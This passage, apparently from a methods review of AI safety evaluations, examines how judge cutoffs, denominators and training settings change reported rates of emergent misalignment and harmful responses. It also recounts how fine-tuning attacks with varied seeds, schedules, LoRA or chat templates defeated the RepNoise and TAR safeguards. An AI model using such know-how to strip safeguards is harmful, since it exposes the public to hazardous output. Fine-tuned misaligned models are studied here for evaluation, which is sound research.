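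The formula also applies only to single responses, not to an attack success rate based on the best of many tries. With 392 tries per request, as in the attack comparison described earlier, a judge with a specificity of 0.99 and independent mistakes would count almost every request as a success even if all the responses were harmless. To correct such a rate, researchers would need the judge's error rates for whole requests, and people would have to read all the flagged responses to each request in the sample.

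## Setting the cutoff that turns a score into a finding

When a judge returns a score, its sensitivity and specificity depend on the cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more harmful responses but also flags more harmless ones. In an invented example, a classifier gives each of 1,000 responses a score from 0 to 1, and 100 of the responses are truly harmful.

| Cutoff | Harmful responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
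|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 85% |

The responses are the same in every row, but the harmful-response rate an experimenter would report falls from 27.5 to 5.9 percent. The true rate is 10 percent.

The best cutoff depends on what each kind of error costs. If the score is an accurate probability, p, that a response is harmful, flagging the response is worthwhile when

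p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff should be 1/21, or about 0.05. A company that wants to block dangerous answers might reasonably choose that value, but an experimenter who used it to estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers would get a rate that is far too high.

When harmful responses are rare, most flags are false at almost any cutoff. Suppose the same classifier scores 100,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. At a cutoff of 0.5, it flags 80 of the harmful responses and 4,995 (5 percent) of the harmless ones, so only 1.6 percent of its flags are correct. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 increases that share to 4.8 percent, but the classifier then misses half of the harmful responses.

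### The Rekognition dispute

A public argument over a default cutoff began in July 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The ACLU compared photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. It used the default setting, which reports a match when the confidence score is at least 80 percent. Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to photographs of other people.

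The 28 false matches involved about 5 percent of the members, but the error rate was only about two per million comparisons, because comparing some 535 members with 25,000 photographs makes more than 13 million pairs. The example also shows that a confidence score need not be a probability. If it were, at least 80 percent of the reported matches should have been correct.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokesperson said 80 percent was acceptable for recognising everyday objects, but Amazon advised police to use at least 95 percent. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud division, then wrote that the company recommended 99 percent for law enforcement. He described a new test that compared members of Congress with more than 850,000 faces and produced no false matches at that setting. A test of false matches doesn't show how many genuine matches the higher setting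 would miss.

The ACLU answered that 80 percent was Amazon's default and that the service did not require police to change it. This argument gained support in January 2019, when the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a customer Amazon had publicised, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold.

Amazon's test is evidence of how Rekognition performs for customers who follow the company's advice, and the ACLU's is evidence of how it performs for those who change nothing. An experimenter has good reason to choose the default when the claim concerns a product as people use it and there is reason to think they leave the setting alone. But the ACLU's result doesn't show that Rekognition is inaccurate at every setting. Running the same photographs at 80, 95 and 99 percent, with some genuine matches among them, would have tested both sides' claims.

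### Default cutoffs in guard classifiers

Many safety experiments use a guard classifier, a model trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe, either as the judge or as part of the system under test. Some, such as Llama Guard, write the label as text. Under greedy decoding, they write whichever of the two words is more probable, so the cutoff is a relative probability of 0.5. This number appears nowhere in the code, so the experimenter may never have seen it.

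Published error rates for a guard classifier therefore depend on its cutoff as well as its ability to recognise harm. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses but flagged only a tenth of the harmless ones. A lower cutoff might have caught more harmful responses but raised more false alarms. To compare classifiers independently of the cutoff, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one. A high AUROC means that a good cutoff may exist, but the default cutoff could still be a poor choice.

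The cost formula also requires a calibrated classifier, one whose scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 90 percent of the responses it scores at 0.9 are harmful. In a 2025 paper, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration was especially poor on attacks designed to defeat safeguards. Calibration also varied with the model that had written the responses. A cutoff tuned on ordinary responses from one model may therefore be wrong for attacks on another.

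Temperature scaling, one remedy for miscalibrated scores, divides the classifier's token scores by a constant estimated from labelled data. This can make a score of 0.9 correspond to a 90% chance that the label is correct. It doesn't change which of the two labels is more probable, so an experiment that uses the default cutoff of 0.5 will get the same labels as before. Changing them requires a different cutoff or a correction that favours one label over the other.

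A cutoff can also become obsolete when a provider updates its model. OpenAI's moderation tool returns a score for each category of harm, and OpenAI has warned users that rules based on those scores may need recalibration when the underlying model changes. Experimenters who store the raw scores, rather than only yes-or-no labels, can at least apply a different cutoff later.

### The 30 and 50 cutoffs in emergent misalignment research

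No product uses the cutoffs that define emergent misalignment, so the case for testing a product's default settings, that people use them, doesn't apply to these cutoffs. They come from the 2025 paper in which Betley and colleagues discovered the effect. They asked fine-tuned models open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence condition excludes garbled text.

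The original rates of misaligned answers already depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48.

The coherence cutoff has a clearer meaning than the alignment cutoff. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) prints the judge prompts in full. The coherence prompt describes an answer scoring 50 as one that "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused". The alignment prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, "totally misaligned" and "totally aligned", which leaves the judge to interpret intermediate scores such as 30.

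Later papers copied these cutoffs, including *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, which studies fine-tuning on harmless preferences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. But the papers apply the cutoffs to scores from different judges and treat borderline coherence and refusals differently. All six studies below count an alignment score under 30 as misaligned.

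| Study | Judge model | Coherence needed | Treatment of clear refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | above 50, with one exception | excluded |
| *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* | GPT-4o | at least 50 | excluded |
| *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | above 50 | scored like other answers |
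| *Position* (on anthropomorphic misalignment) | GPT-4o mini | above 50 | separate label |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed | at least 50 | scored like other answers |
| Domingues and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini | above 50 | depends on the behaviour |

The judge's instructions differ too. Domingues and colleagues give it a separate rubric for each behaviour, with 50 defined as a partial case. A score of 30 for sycophancy under that rubric therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a score of 30 for general alignment under the original prompt, even though the cutoff is the same.

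### What happens at exactly 30

The difference between "below 30" and "30 or below" matters mainly because judges tend to give round numbers instead of using the whole scale. When Nadaf examined 2,100 scored responses from fine-tuned models, the alignment scores took only ten values, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the responses scored either 20 or 30. Since 20 counts as misaligned and 30 does not, the reported rate mostly depended on how often the judge gave 20 rather than 30.

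The *Position* paper on anthropomorphic misalignment measured the effect by applying both versions of the rule to the same responses. It also tried a weighted score, which uses the probabilities the judge assigns to all the numbers it could have written:

s = Σ t · p(t) / Σ p(t)

Here t is a number on the scale and p(t) is its probability. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.30 to a score of 20, 0.45 to 30 and 0.25 to 40. Under the usual rule, the response is not misaligned if we use the most likely score, 30, but it is misaligned if we use the weighted score, 29.5.

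| Training data | Judge | Misaligned if 30 counts | Misaligned if 30 doesn't count | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 42.0% | 26.9% | 32.7% |
| Aesthetic preferences | GPT-4o mini | 9.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Aesthetic preferences | GPT-5 mini | 12.9% | 8.0% | not available |
| Scatological answers | GPT-4o mini | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Scatological answers | GPT-5 mini | 7.2% | 5.2% | not available |

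Whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts changes the result for the legal data by 15 percentage points. This choice also affects the paper's comparison of its harmless aesthetic data with the earlier rate of 4.01 percent after training on misaligned code. Without weighting, the aesthetic data would have produced a rate either slightly lower than the code's or more than twice as high, depending on which rule was used.

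Weighted scores rarely equal exactly 30, so they give the same rate under both versions of the rule. This solves the boundary problem, but the rate could still change at a cutoff of 25 or 35. Weighting also requires a judge that returns token probabilities. Domingues and colleagues had to rule out many newer OpenAI models because they returned no probabilities or too few, and GPT-6 Astra rejected requests for them. An experimenter who needs one of those models could have it score each response several times and average the scores.

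The weighted method can also fail without an error message. Nadaf found that the Qwen judge writes a number one digit at a time, so software that reads only the first token records 85 as 8. Every coherence score then falls below 50, and the filter rejects every response. Scoring a few answers with known labels before the main run exposes this kind of fault.

### How the denominator changes the rate

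The coherence filter also determines the denominator of the misalignment rate. The *Position* paper on anthropomorphic misalignment collected 1,200 answers from each model, 150 to each of eight questions.

| Training data | Misaligned | Coherent | Share of coherent responses | Share of all 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 54 | 918 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Scatological answers | 47 | 1,039 | 4.5% | 3.9% |

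Dividing by all responses instead of only the coherent ones more than halves the gap between the models, from 1.4 points to 0.6. Much of the apparent difference in misalignment came from how often the models gave coherent answers. Both denominators are valid, but dividing by coherent responses measures how often a model's coherent answers are misaligned, while dividing by all responses measures how often a user would get a coherent misaligned answer.

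When many responses are incoherent, the choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. Nadaf induced misalignment in an ordinary model by adding a pattern to its internal activations at different strengths. At the highest strength that left the text fluent, 98.1 percent of responses were coherent and the misaligned rate was 45.4 percent. At the next strength, only 4.7 percent were coherent and the misaligned rate fell to 5.4 percent. (The misaligned rate can exceed the coherent share because it is an average over questions, not a share of all responses.) But 87.4 percent of the coherent answers at that strength were misaligned, so the misaligned rate alone would wrongly suggest that the stronger intervention made the model safer.

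In the same experiment, one set of 700 responses gave a rate of 45.4, 50.4 or 58.3 percent, depending on other counting rules. The lowest rate comes from averaging over questions and leaving out answers close to the subject of the narrow training data. The middle rate comes from leaving out the same answers but weighting each response equally, and the highest also includes those answers. The rate rose with the strength of the intervention under all three rules, as long as the text stayed fluent.

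Refusals raise the same problem. Domingues and colleagues keep them in the denominator when refusing is the aligned response, as with a request for dangerous content. They exclude them when the judge compares an answer with a known fact, because a refusal contains nothing to compare. In an invented example, a model gives 100 coherent responses before fine-tuning, of which 60 are refusals and 10 are misaligned. Afterwards it never refuses, and 15 of its 100 responses are misaligned. The misalignment rate rises from 10 to 15 percent if refusals are included, but falls from 25 to 15 percent if they are excluded.

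Domingues and colleagues checked whether their filters had distorted the results in this way. They recalculated each change in behaviour using only the test items with valid scores both before and after fine-tuning. The new results correlated almost perfectly with the originals across 752 combinations of model, training data and behaviour. The filters therefore caused little distortion, but they could cause more in a study with less coherent models.

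Deciding what counts as a refusal also takes a cutoff. Domingues and colleagues record a refusal when the judge gives its refusal label more probability than all the numerical scores together. They exclude a response if the judge puts less than a quarter of its probability on any valid answer. When most of the probability went to something other than a number but a score was still readable, the two judges agreed poorly with people (κ = 0.22 and 0.32). Only about 20 labelled responses were of this kind, so the figures are rough, but they are a reason to count such scores separately.

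### Moving the emergent misalignment cutoffs

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest test of the 30 and 50 cutoffs. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and ranked the models by how much their misaligned behaviour increased. They repeated the analysis with alignment cutoffs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, combined with coherence cutoffs of 30, 50 and 70.

The ranking hardly changed. Its correlation with the original was never below 0.976, the value when two neighbours out of eight models swap places. All the changes occurred among four models with nearly equal scores, from 0.197 to 0.236, while the most affected model scored 0.565. For every model with a measurable effect, the standard deviation of the score across the 15 combinations was at most 12 percent of its mean. This is strong evidence that a ranking is stable when it averages over thousands of test items and uses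 weighted scores. A ranking based on eight questions and whole-number scores could change more easily.

Other analyses changed one cutoff at a time. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained misaligned models to give consistent answers and measured whether this made them more or less aligned. They moved the alignment cutoff between 20 and 40, and at every value the direction of the effect stayed the same in more than 96 percent of runs. It reversed only in the few remaining individual runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses a cutoff of 70 on its own misalignment score and repeats the analysis with cutoffs from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning held for all four models and all three tasks.

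*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* keeps the cutoffs of 30 and 50 fixed and tests a different one. The study builds a monitor that predicts a model's misaligned rate from its internal activations during training. The study calls a saved version of the model dangerous if the measured rate exceeds 6 percent, and its appendix tries thresholds from 1 to 20 percent. A threshold of 5 percent gave a slightly better overall score than 6 percent on the data used for tuning (93.6 against 93.4), but the monitor then missed 16.0 percent of dangerous versions instead of 8.4 percent.

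Whether a version of the model crosses that threshold still depends on the coherence filter. Each version answers 72 questions once. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned ones make 5.6 percent and the version is labeled safe. If the filter removes six harmless answers, the same four make 6.1 percent and the version is labeled dangerous. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4o as the judge made no difference to the safe or dangerous label of any of the 36 models compared, although the two agreed only moderately well on which individual answers were misaligned (κ = 0.69).

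Dubiński and colleagues raised the coherence cutoff from 50 to 99 for answers written in a code template, to keep only the clearly coherent ones. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With no system prompt, at most 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers in the template, 22.3 percent were misaligned when only 20 percent of the data was insecure code.

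The two rates therefore come from different filters. Calculating the rate for the template answers with a cutoff of 50 would show how much the stricter filter contributed to the gap. It probably contributed little. To raise the rate from 0.4 percent to 22.3 percent by itself, the filter would have to remove about 98 percent of the answers while keeping every misaligned one.

No cutoff in these analyses reverses the main claim about emergent misalignment, that narrow fine-tuning can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A cutoff could reverse it only if the score distributions crossed, as they did for the invented models A and B, where one gave a larger number of mildly harmful answers and the other a larger number of severely harmful ones. If fine-tuning increases the share of answers below every possible cutoff, no cutoff can make the fine-tuned model look better than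 the original.

The average alignment score doesn't use the alignment cutoff, so it provides a simple check on whether a result depends on that cutoff. When Nadaf blocked a particular set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning, the misaligned rate fell from 27.7 percent to zero and the average alignment score rose by 59.4 points. An effect that large is unlikely to depend on setting the cutoff at 30.

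Nadaf also failed to reproduce Betley and colleagues' finding that insecure code caused much less misalignment when the user asked for it for teaching purposes. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, the misalignment rates were 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The cutoff probably isn't responsible, since the models trained on ordinary insecure code also had better average alignment scores partway through training. The smaller model, the different judge or the training settings could have contributed.

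### Choosing and checking a cutoff

An experimenter should choose the cutoff before seeing the main results, using responses that won't appear in them. Reading 20 or 30 responses on each side of a proposed cutoff will show whether the two groups differ in a way that matters to the claim. If people can't tell the groups apart, the judge needs clearer descriptions of the points on its scale. For emergent misalignment, also reporting the result at the standard cutoffs of 30 and 50 lets readers compare it with earlier work.

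Once the judge has scored the responses, the experimenter can recalculate the rate at every cutoff without running the judge again. A graph of the rate against the cutoff, with one line per model, will show whether the lines cross. If they do, the experimenter should state the range in which the finding holds, as in "model A is safer at cutoffs below 35". The experimenter should also count the responses that score exactly at the cutoff and state whether the rate includes them.

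A results table should give the total number of responses and the numbers that were incoherent, refused, impossible to score and misaligned, so that readers can calculate the rate with a different denominator. When one condition has many more exclusions than the other, the experimenter can also calculate the most extreme possible result. In the aesthetic-preferences experiment, counting all 282 responses that failed the coherence filter as misaligned would raise the rate from 4.5 to 28 percent of the total. That assumption is implausible, but it shows how much the rate could depend on the filter.

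A change elsewhere in the experiment can make a good cutoff wrong. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports that rewording the prompts used to build its monitor barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.989 to 0.984. But at the old alarm cutoff of 6 percent, the monitor missed 8.8 percent of dangerous versions instead of 1.8 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 5.1 percent reduced the misses to 4.6 percent. The monitor's scores had shifted, but it could still tell dangerous versions from safe ones, so the AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

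## Choosing training settings in fine-tuning experiments

To test a new training setting, experimenters have to train the model again, which can take hours or days, whereas they can recalculate a result at a new cutoff in seconds. They therefore often use one set of values from an earlier paper and train only once.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model becomes more likely to write the responses in the training data. In the simplest version, each adjustment, or step, is

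θ_new = θ_old − η · g

where θ stands for the weights and g, the gradient, is the direction in which the model's error on the current examples grows fastest. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move in one step. The batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the software averages before it takes a step. Warmup is an opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value, which prevents large, erratic steps at the start. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and a common one, AdamW, adapts the step size for each weight. The random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order in which the model sees the examples.

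Experimenters also choose the number of epochs, or passes through the data, and whether to train all the weights or use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The batch size in a configuration file may be smaller than the real one, because the file often gives the number of examples per graphics processor, and the software may also combine several batches before each weight update (gradient accumulation). With a listed batch size of 8, two processors and four accumulated batches, the real batch size is 64.

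### Harmless data and weakened refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024) reported that a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests even after fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this damage came from the training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with responses, and sent it 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. With the earlier paper's settings, 16.0 percent of the responses contained no phrase from a list of refusals. With the best settings they found, 4.6 percent did.

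The experiments varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs, with longer training when a setting slowed learning. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, tuning these settings cut the share of responses that a keyword list counted as unsafe from 18.5 to 8.1 percent. The keyword list is crude, since it counts any response containing the word "illegal" as safe. But average scores from a GPT-4o judge, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), also fell after tuning, for example from 1.59 to 1.34 for Dolly, another harmless dataset.

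Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following scored from 1 to 10. With tuned settings, the score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. Neither change means much, because the same untuned Dolly model scores 3.88 in another of the paper's tables. MT-Bench also tests an ability that the model already had, so a model that learned almost nothing from Dolly could still do well. Weak learning might also explain why training on ten examples of complete obedience led to a harmful-response rate of 45.8 percent under the default settings but zero under the tuned ones, which train the model more gently. Measuring the error on held-out Dolly examples would show whether the tuned model had learned the task.

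Tests on other models and requests give a more mixed picture. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests in disguise, along with complex prompts that are harmless.

| Model, after training on Dolly | AdvBench: harmful responses, default | Same, tuned | WildJailbreak: harmful responses, default | Same, tuned | Score on harmless prompts, default | Same, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
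| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 82.9% | 77.6% |

Tuning reduced harmful responses in all three models but also lowered their scores on harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points. If those lost points are refusals, we can calculate d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, d′ hardly changes for Llama (0.67 to 0.70), but it rises from 0.25 to 0.41 for Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.36 for Phi. So on disguised requests, tuning mostly made Llama more reluctant to answer in general.

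One possible reason the learning rate affects safety more than usefulness is that refusal depends on a narrow range of weight values, which large training steps can easily leave. Two results fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues added random noise to Llama's weights and found that refusals disappeared at a noise level that only slightly reduced the MT-Bench score. Models whose weights had moved further from the original during fine-tuning also gave more harmful responses.

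They also propose a remedy, which keeps a running average of the weights:

average_t = m · average_(t−1) + (1 − m) · θ_t

This cut the Dolly rate to 2.7 percent. But the paper gives m as 0.1 where it describes the experiment and as 0.25 in the table that reports this result. At 0.25, the original model's share of the average would fall to about one millionth after ten steps, too little to preserve anything. The code probably blends the average back into the model during training, so anyone repeating the experiment would need the code as well as the paper.

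### What users who keep the defaults would see

One reply to Kim and colleagues is that ordinary users don't tune their settings for safety. If they keep the defaults, the 16 percent figure still applies to them, and the lower figure applies only to what a careful expert could achieve.

Kim and colleagues took their default settings from an earlier research paper, not from a survey of users or the documentation of a fine-tuning service, so the settings may differ from those users would choose. They used a batch size of 8 on each of two processors, so a user who copied that number onto a single processor would train with half the total batch size. Many users would also choose LoRA because it needs less memory. In the same study, LoRA gave a rate of 3.7 percent on AdvBench, close to the tuned result.

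The training data also affects the risk. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Orca, a third harmless dataset, the model gave no harmful responses to the 520 requests, and after 50,000 examples it gave one. A user's risk therefore depends on the model, data and training method, and estimating a single figure for "ordinary users" would require a sample of what they do. Researchers could collect the settings that people publish with their fine-tuned models, or use the defaults of a popular fine-tuning service, and weight the results accordingly.

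The claim that harmless fine-tuning *can* weaken refusals still holds. The effect appeared in three model families under settings that a competent researcher had considered reasonable, and even the tuned Qwen and Phi models gave harmful responses to 13 and 18 percent of AdvBench requests. The study refutes the stronger claim that such damage is unavoidable. It also shows that 16 percent is a poor general estimate and could be too high or too low for another user.

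A search for the worst case would also give a poor estimate. For *TamperBench*, a benchmark of how well safeguards withstand changes to a model, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless text under up to 40 combinations of settings. They report the most harmful result that left the model's general ability mostly intact. This result can show whether harmless training could do serious damage under some settings, but it is weak evidence of how often it does.

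### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so several research groups have tried to build safeguards that fine-tuning can't easily remove. Rosati and colleagues developed RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. They reported that the protected model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

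Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a second method, TAR. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and minimises

λ₁ · (safety loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ · (loss of ordinary ability)

where the two λ values set the balance between safety and usefulness. One version of the paper claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps in tests with up to 26 attacks, and a later version claims resistance to 5,000 steps in tests with 28.

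In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated parts of both evaluations on the published models. For TAR, they used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing scores 25 percent, and a successful safeguard should keep a model's score near that level.

The code for evaluating RepNoise disabled data shuffling, so the model saw the examples in the same order every time. It also used greedy decoding, so the experiment had no randomness. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times with different seeds.

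| | RepNoise | TAR, biosecurity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | little harmful output at the three learning rates tested | near 25% in two configurations, about 45% in a third |
| Worst of five seeds, original code | about as harmful as the unprotected model at two of three learning rates | above 60% in all three configurations |
| Standard trainer instead of the original one | attacks succeeded more consistently | attacks were generally more stable and successful |

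The originally reported results all fell within the range of the five new runs, so the first teams had reported what they saw, which was one draw from a wide distribution. If an attack succeeds in 40 percent of runs, a team that does one run has a 60 percent chance of missing it, and a team that does five has only an 8 percent chance. Five failures in a row are still weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible at the 95 percent level with a success rate as high as 45 percent.

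The third row compares two pieces of training software with the same nominal settings. Both original teams had written their own trainers, and Qi and colleagues replaced them with the widely used Hugging Face trainer. For RepNoise, the two trainers also differed slightly in which tokens counted towards the loss. The learning rate, batch size and optimiser therefore don't fully define a training run, so experimenters should also record the trainer and its version.

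Changing the learning-rate schedule had an even clearer effect on TAR. Under two of the original configurations, the error jumped during the first few steps because the gradients were very large. A schedule with a gentler start largely removed the jump, and the model then regained most of its score in every run. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the start of training unstable. Researchers who tested only the original schedule could not have told this instability apart from removal of the knowledge.

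Training TAR on the data it was supposed to remember, rather than the hazardous material it was supposed to forget, largely restored its hazardous-knowledge score. This is further evidence that the knowledge was still there. TAR may still make attacks harder, but the result contradicts the claim that the knowledge was "unlearned".

### A template that changed the score without training

The first public version of TAR also scored differently when Qi and colleagues changed only the format of the questions. The standard WMDP procedure gives the model each question without a chat template and checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token. The model scored about 25 percent under that procedure and above 45 percent with the same questions in Llama 3's official chat template.

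With the template, the model tended to answer in full sentences, so its most likely first token was no longer a reliable guide to its answer. GPT-4o and human readers instead extracted the chosen option from the text, and both methods gave scores above 45 percent. Because the template and the scoring method changed together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects, but it shows that the original score of 25 percent understated how well the model could answer the questions.

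Tamirisa and colleagues then released a second version after finding that biology texts had contaminated the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The first version had therefore been trained to keep some of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. After they removed those texts, the template no longer raised the score. The results of Qi and colleagues show that the correction had a drawback.

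| Measure | Unprotected Llama 3 8B | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful responses (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, so the last row means that version 2's answers were much less fluent. The questions were harmless ones such as "What is microbiology?", but many of the answers were nonsense. Version 2 was better than version 1 at keeping hazardous knowledge out of its answers, at programming and at refusing harmful requests, but worse at answering ordinary biology questions. Both versions gave more harmful responses than the unprotected model, which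 a test of biosecurity knowledge alone would not show.

### What the original authors had disclosed

Both teams had reported some of these weaknesses. Rosati and colleagues warned that high learning rates could break RepNoise. Tamirisa and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, though they did not emphasise this in the paper's main claims.

The main table averaged the results of all 28 attacks, which made the weakness hard to see. For biosecurity, 20 of the attacks varied the same fine-tuning method on the same dataset, and only 2 used LoRA. If, for example, 26 attacks left the WMDP score at 25 percent and 2 raised it to 60 percent, the average would be 27.5 percent. The defence would look almost perfect, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

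An average would suit a claim about customers who weaken a safeguard by accident, but RepNoise and TAR were meant to stop determined attackers. A claim about resisting such attackers can still be limited in scope. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Researchers could similarly state the training methods, range of settings and computing budget that a model's safeguard withstood, and how many seeds they tried.

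### Response length and emergent misalignment

In research on emergent misalignment, training datasets can differ in ways unrelated to their moral content. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases. In one version, they trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Each of the 6,000 training questions had a risky answer and a safe answer, and GPT-4o wrote the safe ones. At regular points during training, the model answered eight unrelated questions 50 times each, and a judge applied the usual cutoffs of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence.

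Training on risky advice made the model misaligned, as earlier work had found. Training on safe advice then seemed to realign it within five steps, or about 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned even during the second phase of risky training. Taken at face value, this would be encouraging, because it suggests that a brief correction works and protects the model afterwards.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match, the apparent protection disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They also conclude that the rapid realignment largely vanished, although the caption to their graph still describes a trend towards realignment soon after the change. The evidence against lasting protection is therefore stronger than the evidence against a fast initial recovery.

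Rao and colleagues did not test why length mattered. Forty long answers may provide more training than 40 short ones. If safe answers were three times as long, 40 of them would contain as many tokens as 120 risky ones. The model may instead have learned to write long answers in a cautious style, which later training on short answers did little to change. Or the judge may give longer answers better scores. Recording the length of the model's answers at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations, as would matching the two phases by tokens instead of examples.

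The experiment used one model family and mainly one dataset, though trends were similar on medical advice. The paper does not mention repeating the training with different seeds, so the sharp dip at step five could partly be a feature of one run. The stated batch size of 2 is also hard to interpret, because it would give the model only 10 examples in five steps. The software probably accumulated four batches per step.

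The finding that narrow training can cause broad misalignment still holds, and Rao and colleagues reproduced it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only half a billion parameters, and with both full fine-tuning and the smallest possible LoRA. With new datasets, up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned and 99 percent were coherent, compared with 6 and 69 percent in earlier work. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also calls the effect robust, and argues that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than the narrow bad behaviour alone. Across training settings, the evidence that emergent misalignment occurs is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how quickly it can be reversed.

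Comparisons between LoRA sizes need particular care because experimenters often change other settings at the same time. Rao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for the smallest LoRA and half that for a larger one. They also changed the scaling factor and the parts of the model that LoRA modified. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* describes an experiment that varied LoRA's rank, which determines how many weights it adds. Above a rank of 192, the model no longer fitted in memory, so the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits. Any difference above that point could come from the rank or the rounding. Also running one smaller rank at 4 bits would show how much the rounding contributes.

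### What to vary first when runs are expensive

The first extra runs should repeat the main experiment with new seeds and data shuffling switched on, so that the experimenter can tell which differences between settings to take seriously. If four seeds give harmful-response rates of 12, 15, 17 and 20 percent, a rate of 14 percent at a new learning rate is unremarkable, but a rate of 5 percent deserves attention.

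The learning rate should come next, with one run at about a third of the inherited value and another at three times the inherited value. It strongly affected safety in the Kim study, and the new schedule changed the result for TAR. The amount of training has to vary with the learning rate, since a low rate can look safe simply because the model has learned less. For a fair comparison, the models should have learned the intended task equally well, even if that took different numbers of steps.

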